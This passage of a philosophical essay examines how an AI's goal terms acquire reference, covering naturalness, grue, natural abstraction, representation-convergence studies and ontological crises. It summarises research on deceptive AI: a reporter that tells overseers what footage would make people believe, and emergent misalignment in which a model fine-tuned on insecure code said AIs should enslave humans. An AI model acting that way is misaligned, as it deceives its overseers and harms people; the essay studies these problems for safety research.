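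Another repair takes comparisons of naturalness as basic, so no definition has to explain why green is more natural than grue, or why being human is more natural than being the proxy of a human. But it is hard to get from comparisons of properties to comparisons of whole interpretations. In the earlier example of "rock", "tree" and "human", comparing candidates word by word produced a cycle. Adding up the lengths of definitions broke the cycle, but this repair doesn't use definitions, so it has no lengths to add.

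The same cycles occur in voting, where one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* reports an argument by Hansen and Morreau that a version of Arrow's theorem poses a problem here. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into one can satisfy a few modest conditions all at once. Here, each word corresponds to a voter.

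The problem is smaller if only the goal term is in doubt. If we hold the terms of the world model fixed, there is just one "voter", so no cycle can arise. But a mere ranking of candidates by naturalness still doesn't determine how to weigh naturalness against fit. It can break a tie between candidates that fit equally well, but it can't settle how many glass replicas an agent would have to collect before "diamond" covered them too.

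Williams has more hope for measuring the length of definitions in a chosen language, such as English, instead of the language of physics. "Shoe" then has a one-word definition. He calls this parochial eligibility. The version that uses unedited English has obvious faults. English contains the word "refers", so the account would be circular. It would also favour distinctions that English happens to draw. Suppose French speakers applied "vert" to a range of colours slightly bluer than green. English has no short expression for that range, so the rule could make "vert" refer to green, against French usage. English also has no words for the basic properties of a sufficiently alien world, though its inhabitants could presumably refer to them.

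Williams therefore suggests editing the language. We could remove semantic and confused terms, and add terms for the near neighbours of any arbitrary distinction, such as the bluer range next to green. Or we could use the combined vocabulary of a finished physics, chemistry and biology. He regards parochial eligibility as an acceptable fallback.

Alien categories are a practical problem with AI. Suppose an agent sorts stones by a feature that has no English word and usually, but not always, coincides with being a diamond. If we measure the length of definitions in English, "diamond" is the simplest candidate nearby, so we may conclude that the agent's goal is about diamonds and that it makes mistakes when the two differ. An inspector would find that conclusion reassuring, but it depends on English having a word for diamonds. Measuring length in the agent's own vocabulary would avoid this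 bias, but would make reference depend on the learner.

### When naturalness overrides use

Lewis needs naturalness to outweigh some differences in fit, as in the case of fool's gold, but it may also outweigh differences that should matter. Chalmers discusses an example that he tentatively attributes to John Hawthorne. A rectangle is much simpler than the convoluted area we call Europe, so if naturalness counts for enough, "Europe" refers to a rectangular area and almost everyone is wrong about where Europe's borders are.

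The same could happen to a diamond maker. Suppose an agent has sorted 100 samples of carbon, accepting 90 diamonds and rejecting 10 pieces of graphite. Diamond fits all 100 decisions, and carbon fits 90. If the definition of diamond has length 30 and that of carbon has length 10, diamond scores 100 − 30λ and carbon scores 90 − 10λ. The agent's term therefore refers to carbon if λ is greater than 0.5.

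In the earlier example of the nuggets, "gold" excluded fool's gold only if λ was greater than about 0.26. To get both cases right, λ must lie between about 0.26 and 0.5, and nothing in Lewis's account requires it to. More evidence widens this range. If the agent had accepted 50 diamonds and rejected 50 pieces of graphite, the upper limit would be 2.5.

Chalmers turns the worry into a dilemma about speakers who know all the relevant facts and have thought carefully about them. Either naturalness can make these speakers wrong about what their words apply to, or it cannot.

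If naturalness can override speakers' judgments, "Europe" might refer to a rectangle rather than the irregular region we call Europe. It might even turn out that vixens are not female foxes, or that a new word does not mean what its inventor stipulated. Overriding speakers' judgments also undermines the evidence for reference magnetism, which consists mainly of such judgments, for example that fool's gold is not gold.

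If naturalness cannot make such speakers wrong, its influence always shows in their own judgments. Weak magnetism, which relies on speakers' intentions, is enough to explain that influence, so a constraint from outside the speakers' theory seems redundant.

Defenders of Lewis can reply that naturalness only breaks the ties that Putnam's argument reveals, and never overrules informed speakers. Chalmers considers this their best option, but answers that naturalness would then need to fix the reference of only one word, "natural", and the speakers' theories could fix the reference of the others. He finds this odd, but allows that naturalness may settle what people mean when they are irrational or have no disposition to answer either way. For example, it might favour plus over quus for numbers too large for anyone to add.

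An agent may not make reflective judgments about its internal terms, but we can run a comparable test by giving it all the relevant information about a sample and seeing whether it still accepts the sample. If a fully informed agent reliably rejects graphite, Chalmers's argument suggests that its goal is not about carbon in general, whatever the value of λ. Naturalness could then affect the content of the goal only where the agent's responses conflict or where it has none. The sealed vault would still be such a case, because the agent can never examine what is inside.

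### Reference by convention

Even if Lewis's rule gave the right result in every case, we could still ask why natural properties attract reference and others do not. Williams develops the answer, from a 1975 paper by the philosopher Hartry Field, that this may ultimately be a matter of convention.

Two imaginary theorists, Sandy and Cate, measure the simplicity of definitions differently. Sandy follows Lewis. Cate uses a language whose basic predicates stand for permuted versions of the natural properties. Where Sandy has a predicate for things with positive charge, for example, Cate has one for the things the permutation maps them to. By Cate's measure, a permuted interpretation of English is the simplest one that fits. If the permutation swaps Billy with the Taj Mahal, Cate concludes that "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal. Yet she and Sandy agree about the truth conditions of every sentence.

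Field required a theory of reference to yield reasonable truth conditions for whole sentences, and to explain reference without presupposing any semantic facts. Sandy's and Cate's theories both do this. Sandy's also matches the way we use the word "refers", but that shows only that it meets Field's requirements in our usual way. Williams compares the choice to driving on the left or the right, since either rule prevents collisions if everyone follows it. If Schwarz is right that Putnam's paradox concerns the truth of whole sentences and not the referents of words, Cate can even answer Putnam as well as Sandy can, because her theory makes the same sentences false.

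Given what we mean by "refers", "Billy" refers to Billy, so this argument doesn't show that reference is indeterminate. It also allows some conventions to be better than others. A country could require everyone to change sides of the road at midday, but a single stopped watch would cause chaos. Sandy's convention may be better than Cate's because Sandy's theory is simpler and interprets people as thinking about balls and tables instead of their proxies.

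But Sandy's theory is simpler only in her own language, so this defence needs a reason to prefer that language. Theodore Sider offers one: we should aim to think in terms that match the structure of the world. Someone who measures definitions in English cannot appeal to this standard, and Williams accepts that the choice of language may then be more deeply conventional.

The argument applies only to choices that leave truth conditions unchanged. Suppose a theorist proposed that "everything" always means everything in some limited part of the world. Williams points out that wanting there to be no suffering is very different from wanting there to be none in a particular region. The proposal would change what people want, so it is not an alternative convention in Field's sense.

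### Designers and machines with different conventions

Suppose designers follow Sandy's convention and an AI that can reason about reference follows Cate's. If the designers ask for a diamond in the safe, the AI can do as they ask, because the whole request has the same truth condition under both conventions.

If they identify the target as whatever a single word refers to, such as "diamond", the AI may mix the two schemes and put the ruby in the safe, as in the earlier example. It is safer to describe many possible situations and check that both sides agree about which ones would satisfy the goal.

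A difference over λ, or over the language used to measure definitions, is more serious because it can change truth conditions. Suppose the designers' language has a single word for diamond, but the simplest candidate in the AI's vocabulary is "hard, clear stone", which also covers some synthetic gems. The same training examples may then give the AI a goal about diamonds if definitions are measured in the designers' language, but a goal about hard, clear stones if they are measured in the AI's.

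If standards of naturalness are conventional, an AI whose standard differs from its designers' has not overlooked any fact about the world, and making it more intelligent or better informed need not change how it interprets its goal. The designers would have to get the AI to share their standard, or provide enough examples of hard, clear stones that are not diamonds for fit with the examples to determine what "diamond" refers to under either standard.

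## Naturalness and the concepts that neural networks learn

If an AI's vocabulary makes "hard, clear stone" simpler than "diamond", we need to know which concepts a real network can represent simply. Lewis's naturalness ranks properties the same way for every speaker and machine, so we can't use it to find out. Learner-relative eligibility instead ranks candidates by how simply a particular learner can represent them. The two rankings can differ. For example, being an electron is far more natural than being red, but a network that learns from photographs will represent being red much more easily.

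How easily a system learns different properties influences which internal states its training produces, and therefore what the trained agent does. Naturalness in Lewis's sense affects training only where natural properties also happen to be easy to learn. In the maze experiment, for example, the agent mostly followed colour instead of shape, although physics gives no reason to consider being yellow more natural than being a line.

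We can measure how simple a property is for a learner by how hard it is for the learner to acquire a state that sorts things as the property does, for instance by how many examples it needs. The length of the learner's own label is not a suitable measure, because a single token for diamonds would be just as short if it referred to momentary stages of diamonds. Diamonds and their stages also tie on difficulty of learning, since one state responds to both. Learner-relative eligibility therefore doesn't settle Quine's cases, though it may still separate diamonds from hard, clear stones.

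### Green and grue

Goodman used the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) to show that evidence alone does not determine which regularities we should expect to continue. With the start of 2030 as an example cutoff, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before then, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

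Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition is longer than that of "green" and mentions a date, since both facts depend on which words we start with. He defined a partner, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2030 and to green things not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our word "green" as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen", which is longer than "grue" and mentions a date.

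Goodman preferred "green" to "grue" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions, so his reason depends on a community's history. Lewis preferred it because green things really resemble each other. A third kind of reason applies to a network that gets its input from a camera. The camera responds to a green stone in 2031 just as it did in 2029. To learn "grue", the network would also need the date and the stone's history as inputs, and have to combine them with the colour. Green is therefore simpler for this network, whatever words anyone uses to describe it.

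A physical learner breaks the symmetry between the two languages because its equipment favours "green" over "grue". But the same equipment can favour a concept its designers don't want. The camera responds to a good glass replica much as it responds to a diamond, so it favours "looks like a diamond" over "diamond".

### How much the starting language matters

A theorem about description length is sometimes taken to show that the choice of language hardly matters. Let *K*ᵤ(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program in language *U* that outputs *x*, and let *K*ᵥ(*x*) be the same for language *V*. Both languages must be universal, meaning that they can express any computation. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov discovered independently in the 1960s, says that there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

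|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

The proof uses an interpreter, written in *U*, that can run any program in *V*. Putting the shortest *V* program for *x* after the interpreter gives a *U* program for *x*. So *K*ᵤ(*x*) is at most *K*ᵥ(*x*) plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every *x*. An interpreter for *U* written in *V* gives the other half of the inequality, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

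A constant of 1,000 bits is negligible for a file of a billion bits, but a single concept may be much shorter than 1,000 bits. Suppose "diamond" takes 300 bits in *U* and "hard, clear stone" takes 350. With *c* = 1,000, the theorem allows them to take 700 and 200 bits in *V*, which reverses their order. The theorem guarantees that two candidates keep their order only if their lengths differ by more than 2*c*, because the shorter one can grow by up to *c* while the longer one shrinks by up to *c*. The constant can also be arbitrarily large, since someone can always design a language that makes a favoured concept short and its rivals long.

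The theorem thus does not replace Lewis's claim that one language is the right one for measuring definitions. It also does not apply directly to neural networks, because they do not search for the shortest program. The concepts they tend to learn depend on their architecture, their data and the way training adjusts their weights. Whether different networks nevertheless tend to learn the same concepts is an empirical question.

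### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which makes two claims. The first is that physical systems can be summarized compactly, because the information about a system that matters far away from it takes far fewer numbers to describe than the system's full state. The second is that many kinds of learner, including humans and neural networks, will find roughly the same summaries and use them as concepts.

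A litre of gas illustrates the first claim. It contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but collisions soon make those details almost useless for prediction. An observer needs little more than the gas's energy, its volume and the number of molecules to predict what it will do a minute later. This is a fact about gases, so an alien or a machine that predicted them efficiently would have reason to track the same quantities. Diamond is a promising case for a similar reason, because almost any small piece of a crystal reveals the structure of the rest.

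If the hypothesis is true, a property's standing in the world and its simplicity for a learner will usually coincide, and designers will have less to fear from an AI's choice of vocabulary. It would not vindicate Lewis's own measure, though. The energy of a gas is a useful summary because of what it predicts, not because its definition in terms of particles is short. That may be an advantage, since Lewis's measure has trouble with ordinary properties that nobody can define physically. (Wentworth also has a theorem about when such summaries translate between different models of the world.)

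In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth describes his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, which is over natural abstraction. He thinks that if the natural abstraction hypothesis failed completely, no faithful translation of human concepts would fit into an AI's internal language. An AI that cared about "humans" would care about its own version of the category, and might replace us with something that also belonged to it but took fewer resources. If the hypothesis holds, a translation exists and is reasonably short. Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

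Even for the gas, which details we can discard depends on what we want to predict. Three numbers are enough for someone running an engine, but not for someone tracking one radioactive molecule. Learners that interact with the world at different scales, or for different purposes, may therefore need different summaries. Agreement among current networks is also ambiguous evidence, because nearly all of them learn from photographs, text and code that people made for human purposes.

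### Evidence that representations converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In their main test, they show two networks the same items, find which items each network represents as most similar to a given one, and count how many appear on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of visual tasks agreed more with each other.

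They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, so the two lists of ten neighbours shared fewer than two items on average. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left it open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

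They also proved a result about an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. With enough data, such a network represents the similarity of two observations *a* and *b*, up to a constant, as

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur close together. The number is high when they turn up together more often than chance would predict. If every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption, and no two events produce the same ones, pictures and captions have the same pattern of co-occurrence. A vision model and a language model will then arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge.

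This kind of convergence concerns structure, so Newman's objection to Russell applies to it. If we paired the representations with different events in a way that preserved every rate of co-occurrence, all the similarities would stay the same. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across modalities but finds the Platonic reading unmotivated. It argues that representations could not converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, on which models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. It adds that without an account of what fixes content, proponents of the hypothesis risk mistaking spurious correlation for representation.

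An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to translate one model's embeddings into another's without showing it any pairs of embeddings of the same text. They used a million passages for each model, with different texts for each. Vec2vec had to produce translations that a second network could not distinguish from the target model's real embeddings, preserve the similarities between texts, and recover the original embedding after translating it there and back.

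On new passages from the same source, the translated embedding was closest to the right one of 8,192 candidates between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some of the perfect scores are weak evidence that the translation worked, because among three models built on the same base network, BERT, the untranslated embeddings were already closest to the right candidate in at least 99% of cases. For the other pairs, this baseline was at chance, so vec2vec must have found a real correspondence. It generalised unevenly to medical records, with accuracy ranging from 100% for one pair of models to 1% for another. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to train the system several times and keep the best run.

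Vec2vec could succeed only because the two sets of embeddings have a distinctive enough shape that one way of matching them fits better than the others. It also worked on texts it had not seen, unlike the unrestricted maps that can match almost any network to an algorithm. But matching two structures does not connect either model to the world.

### How far the agreement goes

Later studies found faults in the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Wider layers raise the score that chance alone produces, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and used the resulting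 scores as a baseline.

Gröger and colleagues reanalysed 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before correction, a standard measure of overall similarity correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability, and after correction at 0.45. The correlation for agreement about neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart things are.

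Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so the ten nearest neighbours made up about 1% of the set. If so small a set contains few vehicles, the same ones will be nearest to a picture of a car in both models. In a larger set, the nearest neighbours may be cars seen from the same angle in the vision model, but captions about the same make of car in the language model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement about the nearest 1% stayed stable, but that 1% now contained 150,000 pictures.

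Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. Six language models also gave closely matching similarities between items within a single category, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. Longer captions brought vision and language models closer together, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. So fine structure is consistent within each kind of model but differs between kinds.

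Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Agreement about all distances implies agreement about neighbours, but not the reverse. They think the fall that Koepke and colleagues found occurred at least partly because the ten nearest neighbours span a much shorter distance in a larger set. They also criticise the correction that Gröger and colleagues used, which looks for the best match among many layers. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction, so they think it is still an open question whether models converge on overall structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates agreement about relations from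 agreement about distances.

It is also unclear how much of the agreement is learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that training made them less alike. Their average similarity was 0.864 when they were untrained, with random weights, and 0.612 after training. The remaining similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input, and the paper attributes it to shared architecture and shared statistics of text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but agrees that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

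The designers of a diamond-making agent need it to separate diamonds from glass replicas and hard, clear synthetic stones. Models trained on pictures and models trained on text diverge at this level of detail. Any two competent models will put diamonds nearer to rubies than to dogs, but this coarse agreement matters less for making diamonds.

### Features that depend on the tool

To find out which concepts a network uses, researchers have to divide its activations into parts. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each pattern of activations from a few items in a large dictionary of features. Many of these features are easy to interpret, and some researchers hoped that the dictionaries would reveal the network's own basic concepts.

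In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), by Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues, compared dictionaries of different sizes. Larger dictionaries contained information that smaller ones missed, but their features often broke down into more basic ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

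These results are evidence against the idea that a network has a single list of concepts that an inspector could read off. They are weaker evidence against natural abstraction, because they concern disagreements between tools applied to one network, and two dictionaries can divide the same information differently. But to say that a goal term refers to whatever is simplest in the agent's own vocabulary, we need to know what that vocabulary is, and the answer partly depends on which dictionary we train.

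### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

Even if a network has the intended concept, another concept that fits the same training may be easier for it to use. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show if the AI carries out a given plan. Its designers train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where people can work out the answer.

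Two different reporters would do well. One translates the predictor's information about the diamond into a "yes" or "no". The other works out what a person who saw the camera footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree whenever people judge correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first answers "no" and the second answers "yes".

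This is a clear case where Lewis's ranking and a learner's may differ. "A person who saw the footage would believe that the diamond is in the vault" takes longer to define than "The diamond is in the vault", because its definition adds an account of human belief to everything in the shorter one. Lewis's rule therefore favours the truth. How complicated each is for the reporter depends on what the predictor already contains. If the predictor has one state that tracks the diamond, translating is easy. If it models the vault in categories that no human uses, translating may be very complicated, while a detailed model of how people interpret video may already be available.

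Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the honest reporter, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or need a lot of computation. For each, they described a situation where it could still fail. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so their examples do not show that the dishonest reporter is likely. The experiments in which probes picked up Alice's opinion instead of a review's sentiment are a small sign that the problem is not purely hypothetical.

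The natural abstraction hypothesis makes the honest reporter more likely, because it implies that a good predictor will represent the diamond compactly. But a good predictor will also represent what people believe compactly if its data contain a lot of human behaviour. Naturalness in this sense helps make both concepts available without determining which one training selects.

### Extending a concept beyond the easy cases

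One might hope for an automatic method of finding the honest reporter which guarantees that its reporter never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", and always outputs at least one correct "yes" outside the set of easy cases that people can judge. We could then add the new case to the easy set and run the method again. Since no round introduces an error, we could start with a small set of ordinary examples and repeat this until the method had classified every case correctly.

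This seems doubtful, because how a concept extends to strange cases often depends on what we care about. Suppose a plan turns the diamond into its mirror image, atom by atom. The diamond would still be in the vault, and nobody would mind. Mirroring a dog in the same way would leave every organ in working order, but the dog could not digest any food on Earth and would starve. Whether the mirror-image dog counts as "healthy" depends on why we wanted a healthy dog. The easy examples contain no information about that, so it is hard to see how the method could have learned it.

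This argument does not prove that such a method is impossible. It assumes that each round will always find a new case, which someone could dispute. A realistic guarantee would also be weaker. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of completing 100 rounds without an error would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The method could also decline to answer when a case is unclear. A planner that required a definite "yes" would then avoid mirror-image dogs without having to classify them.

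There is a simpler reason to doubt the guarantee. Suppose that two concepts agree on all the easy cases but disagree about a new one, and that the method has no other information that separates them. The method receives the same information whichever concept we meant, so the only safe answer is "no". It can safely answer "yes" only by assuming that we did not mean the concept that excludes the new case. An assumption about which concepts people are likely to mean is a standard of eligibility, so a guarantee of this kind cannot replace such a standard.

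### Narrow training and general traits

Recent experiments give evidence about whether language models learn narrow concepts or general ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not mention them. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never gave harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

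The training data fitted "write insecure code" and "behave badly" equally well, and the model learned something close to the second. A control experiment used the same code, but the user asked for insecure examples for a class on computer security. That training did not produce the hostile answers. The difference must therefore come from what the requests implied about the assistant's behaviour.

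Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for an explanation in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025). They trained models to give bad medical advice and found that the bad behaviour stayed confined to medicine only when training also penalised changes in the model's behaviour on other topics. The general solution fitted the training data better for a given amount of change to the model, and random changes to the weights damaged it less. In this sense, general misalignment was simpler for the model than the narrow kind. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to find features that controlled the effect, the most important of which corresponded to a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

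"Behaves badly" has no short definition in terms of physics, so Lewis's measure does not explain why it was easy to learn. The likely explanation is that human writing is full of characters whose faults go together, and a model that predicts such writing needs a compact way to represent them. This is encouraging for designers who want to train a model to be good in general. But it also means the easiest concept to learn may be much broader than the examples suggest, and that teaching the narrower one takes extra work.

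### Whether human values are natural

They are almost certainly not natural in Lewis's sense, because they have no known physical definition. Whether many kinds of learner would find them simple is more controversial. In what appears to be his own comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to resemble ours most where they serve to predict the natural world, so he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects the largest differences in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings, such as "easy to understand". An AI that has nothing like mental effort may not have a similar concept, and may instead sort problems by which of several methods solves them.

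The comment describes human values as heavily reflective, and Wentworth agrees that many of them are. People care about happiness and pain, which are states of their own minds, and want some control over their own futures. By contrast, the goal of a robot that only wanted less blue in the world would hardly refer to the robot. The goal of making diamonds is similar, so success with a diamond-making AI might tell us little about how an AI would represent welfare.

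Another commenter replies that anything that predicts people also has to model what goes on inside them. Treating people as if they pursued goals is an efficient way to predict what they do, so an AI that predicts them well should represent their values fairly explicitly, and perhaps even the values they would reach after further thought. Knowing the right answer helps to predict students' mistakes in mathematics, and in the same way, knowing what people are trying to say about their values helps to predict what they say when they fail to put it clearly. A sceptic in the same discussion objects that there may be no right answer about people's values, because what people pursue differs from what they say they value, and neither extends coherently to unfamiliar circumstances.

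The reply is convincing for models that learn from human writing. The experiments with insecure code support it, since those models evidently had a compact concept of bad behaviour. The reply is less convincing for a learner that has little contact with people. Human values may therefore be simple for learners trained on a particular kind of data, but not for learners in general.

Representing human values also doesn't give a system any reason to pursue them. The commenter who expects an AI to represent our values sees little reason to expect its own goals to relate to them in a way we would like. Wentworth, answering a comment apparently by Yudkowsky, also agrees with him that current training methods cannot reliably give an AI a goal its builders choose, even if the AI has a suitable concept.

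## Whether the target survives a change of world model

An agent that starts with exactly the goal its designers wanted will keep learning. If it learns only that diamonds are rarer than it thought, its plans change but its goal doesn't. When it revises its world model, however, it replaces the basic categories that its goal depends on. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent can't evaluate situations in the new categories until it has translated its goal into them.

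### Four kinds of revision

A revision can refine a category, split it, merge it with another or drop it.

Refining a category means describing the same things in more detail. Chemists once treated carbon atoms as indivisible, and physicists later discovered that each has a nucleus containing six protons. The common-sense response for a diamond-making AI is to replace "carbon atom" in its goal with "atom whose nucleus has six protons". A program needs a rule for this step, which Arbital calls utility rebinding, even though people find it trivial.

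A category splits when the new model has two or more categories where the old one had one. Before Newton, people didn't distinguish an object's mass from its weight. On the Earth's surface, an object with more mass also weighs more, but this can fail when the objects are in different places. A 30-kilogram stone on the Moon has three times the mass of a 10-kilogram stone on Earth, yet weighs only about half as much. Hartry Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, uses a case like this to argue that there is no fact about which stone is heavier in the pre-Newtonian sense. He rejects the alternative that "heavier" stood for nothing, because people would then never have said anything true when they called one thing heavier than another.

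A refinement can conceal a split, because it can make a choice without anyone noticing. If the diamond maker rebinds "carbon" to atoms with six protons, it has also decided that carbon-14 counts, since carbon-14 atoms also have six protons.

An agent may learn that two of its categories are really one. In 1758, Linnaeus listed the mallard as two species. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping 100 ducks of each. When it learns that they are the same species, its original goal doesn't settle whether 100 ducks are now enough or it still needs 200.

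Finally, a revision can drop a category without replacing it, as chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Arbital describes a diamond-making agent for which this would be disastrous. The agent can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms, so when it sees evidence of nuclear physics, it can't conclude that carbon atoms have parts. The simplest explanation open to it is that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the agent's webcam shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it is hard to predict what it would do in ours.

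An agent that could consider other universes, but valued them all equally, would behave in the same way. Suppose every situation without indivisible carbon has the value *k*, and these situations have a total probability of *q* whatever the agent does. They add *q* × *k* to the expected value of every action, so they never affect which action is best. The agent would choose between actions only by their results in the unlikely case that indivisible carbon exists.

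Whether a revision drops a category or only redescribes it depends partly on our theory of reference. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao reports a complaint against each of the main theories. If a term refers to whatever fits its users' description, it is hard to explain how terms keep their referents when theories change, because usually nothing fits the old description. If a term refers to whatever caused its use, terms refer too easily. Something caused the flames that chemists attributed to phlogiston, so a simple causal theory may imply that "phlogiston" referred to it.

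The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought that changes of theory bring changes of reference. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* accepts that the reference of such terms can change, but argues that supporters of this view haven't established it.

### Mass as a goal

Suppose that before 1905 someone gives an agent the goal of increasing the mass in a box. In Newton's physics, an object's mass equals its momentum divided by its velocity and doesn't change with speed. In Einstein's physics, no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass doesn't change with speed, but momentum divided by velocity gives relativistic mass, which equals the rest mass divided by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. The two masses are almost equal at everyday speeds.

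The agent now learns about relativity and accelerates the contents of the box to 0.6 times the speed of light. Since 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1/0.8 = 1.25, their relativistic mass rises by 25%, but the sum of their rest masses doesn't change. The table below compares this with two other things the agent could do.

| Action | Sum of rest masses | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Add 25% more material, at rest | up 25% | up 25% |
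| Accelerate the contents to 0.6*c* | unchanged | up 25% |
| Remove 10% of the material and accelerate the rest to 0.6*c* | down 10% | up 12.5% |

Field introduced the example in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that Newtonians' word "mass" does not determinately refer to either quantity but partially refers to both. On this view, an agent that adds material has achieved its goal. If it instead accelerates the contents, there is no fact about whether it has achieved the goal. There is also no fact if it removes some of the contents and then accelerates the rest, even though this makes things worse on one reading of the goal.

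Reference magnetism can decide between rest mass and relativistic mass. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* accepts that Newtonian usage fitted both equally well, but points out that we interpret Newton as having talked about rest mass all along. Physicists regard rest mass as the more interesting quantity, partly because it doesn't depend on the observer's frame of reference. If the target is the more natural quantity, the agent that accelerates the contents has achieved nothing. A causal theorist could reach the same conclusion by holding that rest mass, but not relativistic mass, enters into causal relations.

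Another view, which Philip Kitcher proposed in a 1978 paper, is that the same word can refer to different things on different occasions. His example was Joseph Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air". Priestley was referring to oxygen when he described breathing the gas he had made, but the term referred to nothing when he meant air with the phlogiston taken out, because there is no phlogiston. We can extend this to "mass". Someone who had just weighed a motionless stone may have referred to rest mass, and someone who had measured how hard it is to deflect a fast particle may have referred to relativistic mass.

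Kitcher's view suits speech, where each utterance has its own history. It is harder to apply to a goal that designers set once and an agent then consults thousands of times. If the target is fixed when the designers set the goal, it depends on which samples or instruments they had in mind, and they may have had none. If it is fixed anew each time the agent consults the goal, the agent may pursue rest mass on one occasion and relativistic mass on another.

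The magnetist's verdict is the neatest of the three, but "rest mass" itself could refer to two things. In Newton's physics, but not in Einstein's, the mass of a full box is the sum of the masses of its parts. If energy from outside sets the contents circulating at 0.6*c* while the box stays still, they contribute 25% more to the rest mass of the whole, though no particle in the box has gained rest mass. The box becomes harder to push and heavier on a scale. So the magnetist also has to say whether the rest mass of the whole or the sum of the rest masses of the parts is the more natural candidate.

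### Fixed and shifting standards

Naturalness, in Lewis's sense, is a feature of the world, so it doesn't change when an agent's theory does. If rest mass is the most natural candidate referent now, it was in Newton's day too. The agent has therefore had the same target throughout, and only its beliefs about that target have changed.

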